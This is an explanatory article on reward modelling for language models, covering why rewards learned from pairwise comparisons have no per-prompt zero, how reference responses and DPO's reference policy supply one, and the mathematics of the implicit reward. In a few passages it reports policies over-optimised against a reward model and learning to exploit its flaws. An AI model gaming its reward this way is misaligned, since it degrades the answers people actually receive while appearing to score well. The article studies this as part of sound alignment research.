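# Reference responses and reference policies: what each makes comparable in learned rewards and DPO's implicit reward

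## Why does a reward learned from comparisons need a reference?

Developers of chatbots usually finish a language model's training with human judgements of its answers. The user sends a *prompt*, written x, and the model returns a *response*, written y. The model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and researchers call this assignment a *policy*, written π(y|x). Training on human judgements shifts the probability towards responses that people prefer.

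People can't grade every response produced during such training, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to grade them instead. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x,y), which it learns to assign from comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that the developers split each ranking into pairs. Comparing responses is easier than grading them. A rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be sure which of two is more accurate, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

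Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so raters never have to judge whether a sonnet is better than a bug fix. The reward model therefore learns how answers to the same prompt compare, but the data don't determine where zero lies for each prompt. Researchers supply a zero with either a reference response or a reference policy. With a reference response, they subtract that response's reward. A reference policy is used in a training method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the trained model's probabilities with those of the reference policy.

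### What the comparisons fix and what they leave open

The usual link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rate competitors from the results of their matches. It sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the one the rater rejected.

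Suppose a reward model scores a warm condolence note at 0.5 and a curt one at −0.5, both written for the same request. It then predicts that raters prefer the warm note 73% of the time. Adding 3 to both scores makes them 3.5 and 2.5, but the difference is still 1, so the predicted preference is still 73%. The same is true of any amount c(x) added to the score of every response to prompt x, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. The training loss doesn't change either, so more comparisons of this sort give no reason to choose one set of scores over the other.

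That amount c(x) is the *per-prompt offset*. The *gap* is the difference between the scores of two responses to one prompt, and the *level* is the score of a single response, measured from the zero of its scale. Comparisons within prompts determine gaps but not levels. Zhao proves the invariance and concludes that the zero of a learned reward is "arbitrary for each prompt".

If every team in a sports league can be linked to every other through some chain of matches, the results determine all the ratings up to one common constant, as *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) notes. If two leagues never play each other, "no amount of data" can rank a team in one against a team in the other, according to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021). The ratings then need one extra condition per league, a rule that *Marginal minimization and sup-norm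 expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) gives for any set of comparisons that falls into separate groups. Each prompt in preference data is like a separate league, so a dataset with 50,000 prompts has 50,000 free constants.

Comparing responses to different prompts would solve this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons and proposes collecting them as well as comparisons within a prompt. The pipelines described here only compare responses to the same prompt.

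### Why one constant for the whole dataset is not enough

A reward learned from comparisons has no natural zero, so early developers chose one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, shifted the finished reward model so that the human-written summaries in the dataset scored 0 on average. The InstructGPT team did the same with the demonstration answers its contractors wrote. In both cases the shift is the same for every prompt, so it cannot remove offsets that differ between prompts.

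The table shows two reward models that make identical predictions. Model B is model A with 3 subtracted on the first prompt and 3 added on the second.

| Prompt | Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| Write a condolence note | Warm note | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Write a condolence note | Curt note | −0.5 | 2.5 |

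Both columns already average zero, so normalising over the dataset changes neither. But "Canberra" has the highest of the four scores in model A and the third highest in model B, below a curt condolence note. Removing the disagreement requires a separate correction for each prompt. In the summarisation dataset, every post came with a human-written summary that could have supplied this correction. Subtracting that summary's reward from the rewards of other summaries of the same post would have cancelled the post's offset, which subtracting the average over all posts could not do.

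### The second reference, in the training objective

A reward model is mostly used to train a policy, and the simplest way to do that is to optimise the policy for the highest score. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* tested this by optimising policies against a reward model with varying strength. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With stronger optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

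The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from where it started. For each prompt, training maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[r(x,y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the *reference policy*, a fixed language model that is usually a copy of the one training starts from. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

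KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The divergence is an average over responses drawn from the trained policy. The quantity averaged is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

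Suppose the warm and the curt note are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. A trained policy that writes the warm note 90% of the time raises the average reward from 0 to 0.4. Its divergence from the reference is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.18, which is less than the 0.4 gain in reward, so the trained policy scores higher than the reference. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, which is more than the gain, so the trained policy scores lower.

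According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty is meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are most trustworthy.

A per-prompt offset doesn't change which policy is best under this objective. Adding 3 to the rewards of both condolence notes raises every policy's average reward by 3, so the 90% policy still gains 0.4 over the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, proves this for any two rewards that differ only by a per-prompt offset. DPO uses this freedom to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and obtains an implicit reward from the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the reference policy's.

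The word "reference" has two meanings here. A *reference response* is an answer to a prompt, or a statistic of several answers, whose reward is the zero point for that prompt. A *reference policy* is a fixed language model whose probabilities are the baseline for the trained policy's probabilities.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses the first kind of zero, counting a response as "good" if its reward exceeds a reference value specific to the prompt. However, the literature uses these terms loosely. In *Poolwise*, a study of how reward models select data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) use "reference policy" to mean the model and sampling settings that produced their reference responses, a meaning unrelated to the KL penalty.

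### Three things people compare

Offsets change neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. But reward models are also used outside training, and whether offsets matter there depends on how the scores are used.

**Ranking answers to one prompt.** In best-of-n selection, a system samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. All n candidates answer the same prompt, so they carry the same offset, and it doesn't affect which one wins. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used this method with up to 64 samples per prompt in *Helping or Herding?*.

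Differing offsets cause problems when the scores of several reward models are combined. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to make selection more robust by combining models, for instance by taking the median or minimum of their scores. Suppose three models have offsets of 0, 10 and 20 on some prompt and otherwise disagree by only a point or two. The median always comes from the second model and the minimum always from the first, so in each case the other two models have no effect on the result. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the reward loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero. In effect, this makes the midpoint of the pair's rewards the zero for that prompt.

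**Comparing gaps across prompts.** Developers often choose DPO training pairs by margin, the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and built pairs from different points of the reward distribution. In most cases, training worked best when the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response was two standard deviations below it. Pairs with a small gap did poorly. When the two responses were one and two standard deviations above the mean, the trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct won only 34.63% of its length-controlled comparisons, well below the models trained on wider gaps. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20–30% of pairs in popular preference datasets, the reward model scored the rejected response at least as high as the preferred one. Filtering the pairs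 by reward margin and prompt quality improved the models trained on them.

Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels that prompt's offset, so the resulting gaps can be compared across prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 on any prompt means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-reward response. The gap measures how reliably raters choose one response over the other, which need not match how much is at stake. For example, raters may agree almost unanimously that a note without a typo beats the same note with one, but split over two pieces of medical advice that differ in something important.

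**Comparing levels across prompts.** Filtering a large pool of answers by a single threshold, or keeping the top 30% of the pool, compares reward levels across prompts, so the offset directly affects which answers are kept. With a threshold of 0, filtering by model A's rewards in the table keeps "Canberra" and the warm note, while filtering by model B's rewards drops "Canberra" and keeps both condolence notes. No comparison in the training data could show which model is right.

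Real reward models are less arbitrary than this, because a single network scores all prompts and cannot set each prompt's offset independently. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that, in linear models, parameters shared between items can determine the ratings even when the items fall into groups that are never compared with each other. The result gives no guarantee for reward models, because a large neural network is far more flexible and can compute an offset from the prompt alone, but it does suggest examining what they learn.

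Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested whether the average reward on a prompt can be predicted from the prompt's text. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and scored them with reward models trained on comparisons. If the rewards for each prompt were shifted by a random offset, the prediction would fail. With one of the reward models, a linear predictor explained between 46% and 59% of the variance in average reward on held-out prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each favours a common scale across prompts, and that answers such as refusals, which score low on all prompts, may help to fix that scale.

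A predictable level can still be wrong, since a network might score all coding prompts high for no good reason. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked the levels against human ratings. On 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated responses, a model's average score for a prompt's responses correlated with their average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When they took the scores from one half of each prompt's responses and the ratings from the other, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. The human ratings on the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.38, so the levels carry a modest amount of information about quality.

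A threshold based on such levels transfers poorly to new datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set one to keep 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. It kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of a successor dataset, HelpSteer2, for five of the six reward models. Some of the increase may reflect real differences between the responses, since those in the two datasets come from different sources.

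Their training experiment is cleaner evidence that comparisons don't fix the reward's level. They trained copies of one small network on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, some with the Bradley–Terry loss and others to reproduce each response's human rating, which does fix the level. The two versions were almost equally good at ranking two answers to the same HelpSteer prompt, with accuracies of 0.668 and 0.681. Each version then picked the top 30% of the whole pool of responses. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, where a random pick averages 2.83, the Bradley–Terry networks' picks averaged 3.04 and the rating-trained networks' picks averaged 3.22.

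## What does subtracting a reference response's reward measure?

With a reference response y_ref as the zero for its prompt, every other answer to that prompt gets a *reference-response score*:

s(x,y) = r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref).

Computing the difference takes two runs of the reward model, one on the prompt with y and one on the same prompt with y_ref. The reward for y_ref is the same for every y, so developers can compute it once per prompt and store it.

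The score is a response's reward minus the reference response's reward for the same prompt, so the per-prompt offset c(x) cancels. Suppose "Sydney" is the reference for the question about Australia's capital and the curt note is the reference for the condolence request. Under model A, the rewards were 2.0 for "Canberra" and −2.0 for "Sydney", so "Canberra" scores 4. Under model B, they were −1.0 and −5.0, so "Canberra" again scores 4. The warm note scores 1 under both models. Whether "Canberra" or the warm note had the higher reward depended on the model, but all the reference-response scores are the same under both.

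### The score as log-odds

The units of s come from the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also writes that model in terms of strengths, where a response with reward r has strength e^r. The probability that a rater prefers y to y_ref is y's share of the two strengths:

P = e^(r(x,y)) / ( e^(r(x,y)) + e^(r(x,y_ref)) ).

Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds that y wins, which are e^(r(x,y)) / e^(r(x,y_ref)), or e^s. Taking logarithms gives

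s(x,y) = log( P / (1 − P) ).

So the score is the log-odds that a rater prefers the response to the reference.

| Score s | Odds of beating the reference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

Negative scores mirror these, so a score of −1 means a 27% chance. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but above 0 it adds less and less to the probability. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 4 to 5 adds about one.

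The score is a gap, so a given score means the same chance of beating the reference on every prompt. "Canberra" has a 98% chance of beating its reference, and the warm note has a 73% chance of beating its own. A filter that keeps responses with s above 0 therefore keeps those that raters would choose over the reference more than half the time. Applied to raw rewards, the same filter kept different responses under model A and model B.

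### Why a high score is not the same as high quality

Suppose we replace the reference for the geography question with another correct answer, one with the same reward as "Canberra". The score of "Canberra" falls from 4 to 0, and the warm note now ranks above it, even though neither response has changed. Changing the reference shifts every score on the prompt by the same amount, the old reference's reward minus the new one's.

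To see what this does across prompts, imagine a true quality scale q(x,y) on which answers to different prompts are comparable, and suppose the learned reward equals q(x,y) + c(x). Subtracting the reference's reward leaves

s(x,y) = q(x,y) − q(x,y_ref).

Subtracting the reference response's reward removes the arbitrary offset c(x), but the score then depends on how good the reference is. If the reference is weak on one prompt and strong on another, an answer to the first prompt scores higher than an equally good answer to the second. The score ranks answers to different prompts by quality only if the references are all equally good, and comparisons within prompts can't show whether they are.

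Raters could settle this by comparing the references with each other across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* gives some reason to think this would work. If the rewards on each prompt follow a normal distribution, two responses to different prompts differ more in reward on average than two responses to the same prompt, which makes the better one easier to pick. This assumes that people can compare a poem with a bug fix as reliably as they compare two poems.

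Without such data, some kind of reference is unavoidable. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, studied how to evaluate a whole model from pairwise preferences. They proved that only a win rate against some chosen competitor, possibly rescaled, both follows the preferences and weights each response by how often the model produces it.

In practice, the strength of a reference varies between prompts. The AlpacaEval benchmark compares chatbots' answers to 805 instructions with those of one fixed model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) models the benchmark's results with a separate difficulty term for each instruction, since the fixed model might be much better at coding, for example, than at other tasks. The regression predicts log-odds, so this term is a per-prompt shift of the kind described above, though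 its size also depends on which chatbot is being tested.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard v2.0, using each model in turn as the reference. For each prompt, they counted how many models beat the reference. When the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, the counts varied widely because Gemma was hard to beat on some prompts and easy to beat on others.

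Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how this shift affects data selection. For each of six reward models, they selected the 30% of HelpSteer responses with the highest raw reward, which is 454 responses. They then subtracted the mean reward of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, written by two small language models, and selected again. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the selected responses' average human rating fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The responses that entered the selection averaged 2.65 to 2.92, while those that dropped out averaged 3.15 to 3.31.

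The selection had moved towards prompts with worse answers. Depending on the reward model, it included 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated. This is probably because when a prompt is easy to answer well, the references are good too, so even good answers score near zero after subtraction. The raw rewards contained some information about these differences between prompts, and the subtraction removed it along with the offset.

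Three of the six reward models were trained on ratings of single responses, which do fix the reward level. But the two largest losses came from models trained on pairwise comparisons, so the rating-trained models don't fully explain the result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean, choosing the fraction on separate prompts. The best fraction was zero for every model, except on one half of the data for one model. A reward model with random offsets should benefit from the subtraction, so these results apply to reward models whose levels are already informative.

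### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference determines what a score of zero means. In the table, τ is the standard deviation of reward across a model's responses to the prompt. The last column shows how far the zero would typically move if a developer redrew the samples. The figure for the percentile assumes normally distributed rewards.

| Reference | Meaning of zero | Cost per prompt | Sampling noise in the zero |
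|---|---|---|---|
| Canned refusal | As good as declining to answer | One scoring | None if the wording is fixed |
| Human-written answer | As good as what one person wrote | One written answer, one scoring | None for a fixed answer, though another writer would set a different zero |
| One model sample | As good as one particular output | One generation, one scoring | τ |
| Mean of k samples | Equal to the model's average reward | k generations, k scorings | τ/√k |
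| 85th percentile of k samples | Better than about 85% of the model's outputs | k generations, k scorings | About 1.5τ/√k |

**Canned refusals** work well as reference responses for harmlessness. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* used variations on "I can't answer that", so a positive score meant that the harmlessness reward model scored the response above a refusal. Refusing is about equally safe whatever the question, so a score of zero comes closer to meaning the same thing across prompts than it does with most references. Refusals work badly as references for helpfulness because almost any real attempt at an answer scores above zero, so the zero point separates few responses.

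**Human-written answers** are expensive unless the text already exists. For film reviews, *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2024) used the opening words of a real review as the prompt and the rest as the reference. For summaries, the references were machine-written summaries that annotators had preferred to an alternative. Unusually, Rita and colleagues trained the model to bring s to zero by minimising s², so the goal was to match the reference's reward, and exceeding it counted as an error.

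**Model samples** can serve as reference responses without human writers. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled up to five responses per prompt from the starting model and scored them before training. During training, they subtracted the mean of these scores from the reward for each new response to the same prompt. Five samples for each of 50,000 prompts would require generating and scoring 250,000 responses.

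Averaging more samples makes the zero steadier. If τ is 1, the zero is off by about 1 point with a single sample, enough to turn a 73% chance of winning into 50% or 88%. With the mean of five samples, it is off by about 0.45. The error is the same for every response to a prompt, so it affects comparisons between prompts but not the gaps between responses to the same prompt. How much this matters in training is less clear. Shen and colleagues blamed the error for weak results with one sample on two tasks, while Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that one reference worked about as well as ten.

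A zero point set from sampled responses also depends on the model that produced them. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used only the six references from a Qwen model instead of all twelve, the average rating of the selected responses fell by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points. Shen and colleagues treat a low average reward as a sign that the starting model handles a prompt badly. That may often be right, but the average includes the prompt's offset, so a low value could also be an accident of the reward model's training.

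**A high percentile** sets a more demanding standard. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* recommends a reference that is good but within the model's reach, and uses the 85th percentile of 64 sampled rewards for helpfulness. The researchers estimated this percentile by training two networks to predict the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the prompt, and assuming a normal distribution. The trained networks can estimate the reference reward for a new prompt without sampling, but if that prompt's rewards are skewed, the estimate will be at a different percentile. When the researchers combined helpfulness with harmlessness, they lowered the reference to the 75th percentile or the median because satisfying both is harder.

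### Averaging rewards and averaging probabilities

Several references can be combined in more than one way. Shen and colleagues average the differences r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref), which is the same as subtracting the references' mean reward from r(x,y). This gives the average log-odds that y beats each reference. Fu and colleagues convert each difference into a probability with σ, then average the probabilities. This gives the probability that y beats a reference picked at random from the set.

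Averaging the reference rewards and averaging the win probabilities can rank responses to different prompts differently. Suppose the references on one prompt have rewards of 0, 0 and 6, and a response has a reward of 2. The mean reference reward is also 2, so the response scores 0, which would imply a 50% chance of winning. Its actual chances against the three references are 88%, 88% and 2%, which average 59%. On a second prompt, all three references have a reward of 0 and a response has a reward of 0.2, so it scores 0.2 and has a 55% chance of winning. The second response therefore has the higher score but the lower average chance of winning. Within a single prompt, the two methods always give the same order, because both results rise with the response's reward.

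The disagreement arises because log-odds magnify differences near 0% and 100%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the log-odds as one from 50% to 91%. One very good or very bad reference can therefore change the average log-odds a lot, but it can change the average probability by at most its share of the set. Zhang and Ranganath make the same distinction for whole models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward is the average log-odds of winning plus a constant, while an ordinary win rate averages the probabilities.

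*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) goes further and uses only the order of the rewards. A response scores 1 for each reference with a lower reward, 0 for each with a higher reward and a half for each tie. The average is the response's rank among the references, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a constant to all the rewards leaves this rank unchanged, as does any other transformation that keeps them in the same order, but the rank doesn't show how large the gaps between rewards are. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 references per prompt, which by their error bound puts every response's estimated rank within 0.14 of its true value with 95% probability.

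They also plotted rewards against ranks for ten prompts and found that the relationship differed between prompts, so the same score can rank high on one prompt and near the middle on another. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a response that scores 1 above the median beats 98% of the model's outputs. With a standard deviation of 3, it beats only 63%.

### What the log-odds reading assumes

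Reading s as log-odds assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is a strong requirement. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Under the model, they must then prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time, because the log-odds add up. Real raters may not fit this pattern. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier work in which preferences were not even transitive, so a response that beat the reference did not always beat C, even though the reference did. In such cases no set of rewards can reproduce all the preferences, and the score only approximates the log-odds of a direct comparison.

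The probabilities also have to be accurate, and large ones may not be. Fu and colleagues compared their reward model's predicted chance that a response beats the reference with win rates judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two tracked each other until the predicted chance reached about 80%, or a score of about 1.4, then the relationship weakened. The responses came from policies trained to raise their reward, so some of the highest scores probably reflect flaws in the reward model that the policies learned to exploit.

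This is a reason to avoid references that are far better or far worse than the responses under comparison, because they push scores into the unreliable range. Extreme references are also uninformative when a judge returns only a verdict. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that o3, the strongest of their 22 models, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so about two-thirds of the comparisons with o3 didn't help rank the other models. With o3 as the reference, the ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible pairings, compared with 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B.

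The reward model has to score the reference response accurately. If it overrates the curt condolence note by 1 point, every other response to that request loses 1 point, so the subtraction replaces one per-prompt offset with another. The warm note drops from 1 to 0, and its predicted chance of beating the curt note drops from 73% to 50%. Averaging over several references reduces independent errors, but not errors that all the references share.

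Length is a plausible source of shared error. Dubois and colleagues asked the reference model in AlpacaEval to answer concisely and then at length, and compared both sets of answers with its usual ones. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the long ones 64.3%, a difference of about 1.8 points of log-odds. The judge was a language model, but a reward model with a similar length bias would give long references higher rewards, so more would be subtracted from the responses compared with them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used references two to three times as long as the responses they were selecting. Length can't fully explain their losses, though, because the selected responses also got worse when the references were the other HelpSteer responses to the same prompt.

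Standard tests of reward models would miss an error of this kind, because they only compare answers to the same prompt.

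## What does DPO's implicit reward measure?

DPO's *implicit reward* is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's and the reference policy's probability of a response:

r̂(x,y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

If training has doubled a response's probability, r̂ is β · log 2, and if training has halved it, r̂ is −β · log 2. These values are 0.07 and −0.07 at β = 0.1, the default setting of Rafailov and colleagues. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes the log-ratio as how much the policy has raised a response's probability relative to the reference model. Training usually starts from the reference policy, so every response initially scores 0.

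The log-ratio counts as a reward, even though its formula doesn't include human preferences, because it can be derived from the standard training objective. That objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. The policy that maximises it has an exact formula, and solving that formula for the reward gives the log-ratio.

### From the training objective to the log-ratio

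Take one prompt x and one reward r, and suppose the policy can give any probability to any response. The objective is then the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation compares π with a particular candidate. The candidate multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), which favours high rewards, and then divides by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one:

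π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The constant Z(x) is the *partition function*. It is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β) on the prompt, so it has the same value for every response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Putting this expression into the objective leaves

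β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero. This happens only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

For the condolence request, model A gave the warm note a reward of 0.5 and the curt note −0.5, and the reference policy wrote each half the time. At β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 2.72 for the warm note and 0.37 for the curt one, so their average, Z(x), is 1.54. The optimal policy writes the warm note with probability 0.5 · 2.72 / 1.54, or 88%. The policy that wrote it 90% of the time had therefore moved slightly too far from the reference policy.

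### How DPO avoids the partition function

Computing Z(x) exactly takes a sum over every response the model could write, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. DPO doesn't need it, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only gaps. The term β · log Z(x) is the same in the rewards of any two responses to one prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

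r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β · log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ).

Rafailov and colleagues put this gap into the usual loss for training reward models, with the policy under training in place of π*. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ),

averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. This is the reward-model loss with r̂ in place of r. Each comparison takes four log-probabilities, two from each policy, and training doesn't have to generate any text.

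At the start, both implicit rewards are 0, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers y_w is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Once the implicit reward of y_w exceeds that of y_l by 1, the predicted chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Each training step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a strength proportional to σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)), the predicted chance that a rater prefers y_l. This chance falls from 50% to 27% at a gap of 1 and 2% at a gap of 4, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

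The value of β determines how much the responses' relative probabilities must change to produce a given reward gap. At β = 0.5, a gap of 1 means that the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of e², or about 7.4. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The reward's scale therefore affects the optimal policy, unlike its offset. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by that constant.

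Anyone who computes r̂ from a finished model should therefore use the β it was trained with. The gap between two implicit rewards then means the same as the gap between two ordinary rewards, so it is comparable across prompts.

The reference policy also has to be the right one. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how reward models hold up under realistic changes to their inputs, sets π_ref(y|x) to 1 for DPO models whose reference model isn't available, so the score becomes β · log π(y|x). This changes the differences between responses' scores as well as the scores themselves. A response that was already likely under the reference policy keeps that advantage in its score and can outscore one that raters prefer.

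### What a score of zero means

The rearranged formula for the reward also gives the level of r̂. Writing V(x) for β · log Z(x), the implicit reward of the optimal policy is

r̂(x,y) = r(x,y) − V(x).

So r̂, like the reference-response score, is the reward measured from a separate zero for each prompt. For r̂, the zero is V(x), which depends on all the responses the reference policy might give.

Subtracting V(x) removes the per-prompt offset. Adding c(x) to every reward on a prompt multiplies each exp(r/β), and therefore Z(x), by exp(c(x)/β), which raises V(x) by exactly c(x). Because the reward and its zero point V(x) shift by the same amount, r̂ stays the same.

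Rafailov and colleagues call V(x) the *soft value* of the reference policy. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces the formula to earlier work on "soft" reinforcement learning. V(x) is the highest score any policy can reach on the prompt under the training objective, since the objective equals V(x) minus β · KL(π ‖ π*).

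Two identities show where V(x) lies among the rewards. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, writes it as the reference policy's average reward plus a divergence:

V(x) = E_ref[r(x,y)] + β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the optimal policy's average reward and subtracts one:

V(x) = E_π*[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

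The soft value is therefore at least the average reward of the reference policy and at most that of the optimal policy. For the condolence request, these averages are 0 and 0.38, and V(x) is 0.22. The warm note's implicit reward is 0.5 − 0.22 = 0.28 and the curt note's is −0.5 − 0.22 = −0.72, so the gap between them is still 1.

β determines where V(x) falls in this range of rewards. When β is large, the policy must stay close to the reference policy, and *DGRO* (2025) shows that V(x) approaches the reference policy's average reward. When β is small, the policy can move further away, and V(x) approaches the highest reward available. For the two notes, V(x) is 0.02 at β = 5, 0.22 at β = 0.5 and 0.43 at β = 0.1, with an upper limit of 0.5. Changing β therefore changes the zero of the scale as well as the strength of the penalty.

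Rafailov and colleagues describe the older practice of subtracting the reward of a human-written answer as essentially a one-sample estimate of the soft value, V(x). With one sample, the average of exp(r/β) is that sample's own exp(r/β), and β times its logarithm is the sample's reward. The estimate is rough. Responses drawn from the reference policy have an average reward below V(x), so a one-sample estimate is too low on average. A human-written answer isn't drawn from the reference policy, and may be far better than anything that policy usually writes.

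As with a reference response, removing the offset doesn't make the score a measure of quality. An answer to a prompt that the reference policy handles well scores lower than an equally good answer to a prompt that it handles badly. If all possible answers to a prompt are equally good, they all score 0, even if they are all terrible.

### Does the partition function equal one?

Z(x) is the constant that makes the optimal policy's probabilities sum to one. It need not equal 1 for a model trained with DPO, even though a language model's probabilities always sum to one. For the condolence request, Z(x) was 1.54, so r̂ was not the full reward.

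Inconsistent definitions in the literature make it harder to tell what the implicit reward measures. *Reward Auditor* includes β · log Z(x) in its formula for the implicit reward, while Rafailov and colleagues leave it out. In their appendix, they first describe Z(x) as a function of only the prompt and the reference policy, then note a few pages later that it also depends on the reward.

That dependence on the reward resolves the problem. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards *equivalent* if they differ only by a per-prompt offset. All the rewards that are equivalent to one another form an *equivalence class*. Within a class, the predicted preferences (their Lemma 1) and the optimal policy (Lemma 2) are the same, but the partition function differs. At β = 0.5, three equivalent rewards for the condolence request give these values:

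| | Model A | Model B | Projected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the warm note | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| Reward of the curt note | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.72 |
| Partition function Z(x) | 1.54 | 623 | 1 |
| Soft value V(x) | 0.22 | 3.22 | 0 |
| Optimal probability of the warm note | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The optimal policy is the same in all three columns. For each column's reward, Z(x) is the constant that makes the policy's probabilities sum to one. Model B's rewards are 3 points higher than model A's, so its Z(x) is e⁶, or about 403, times as large.

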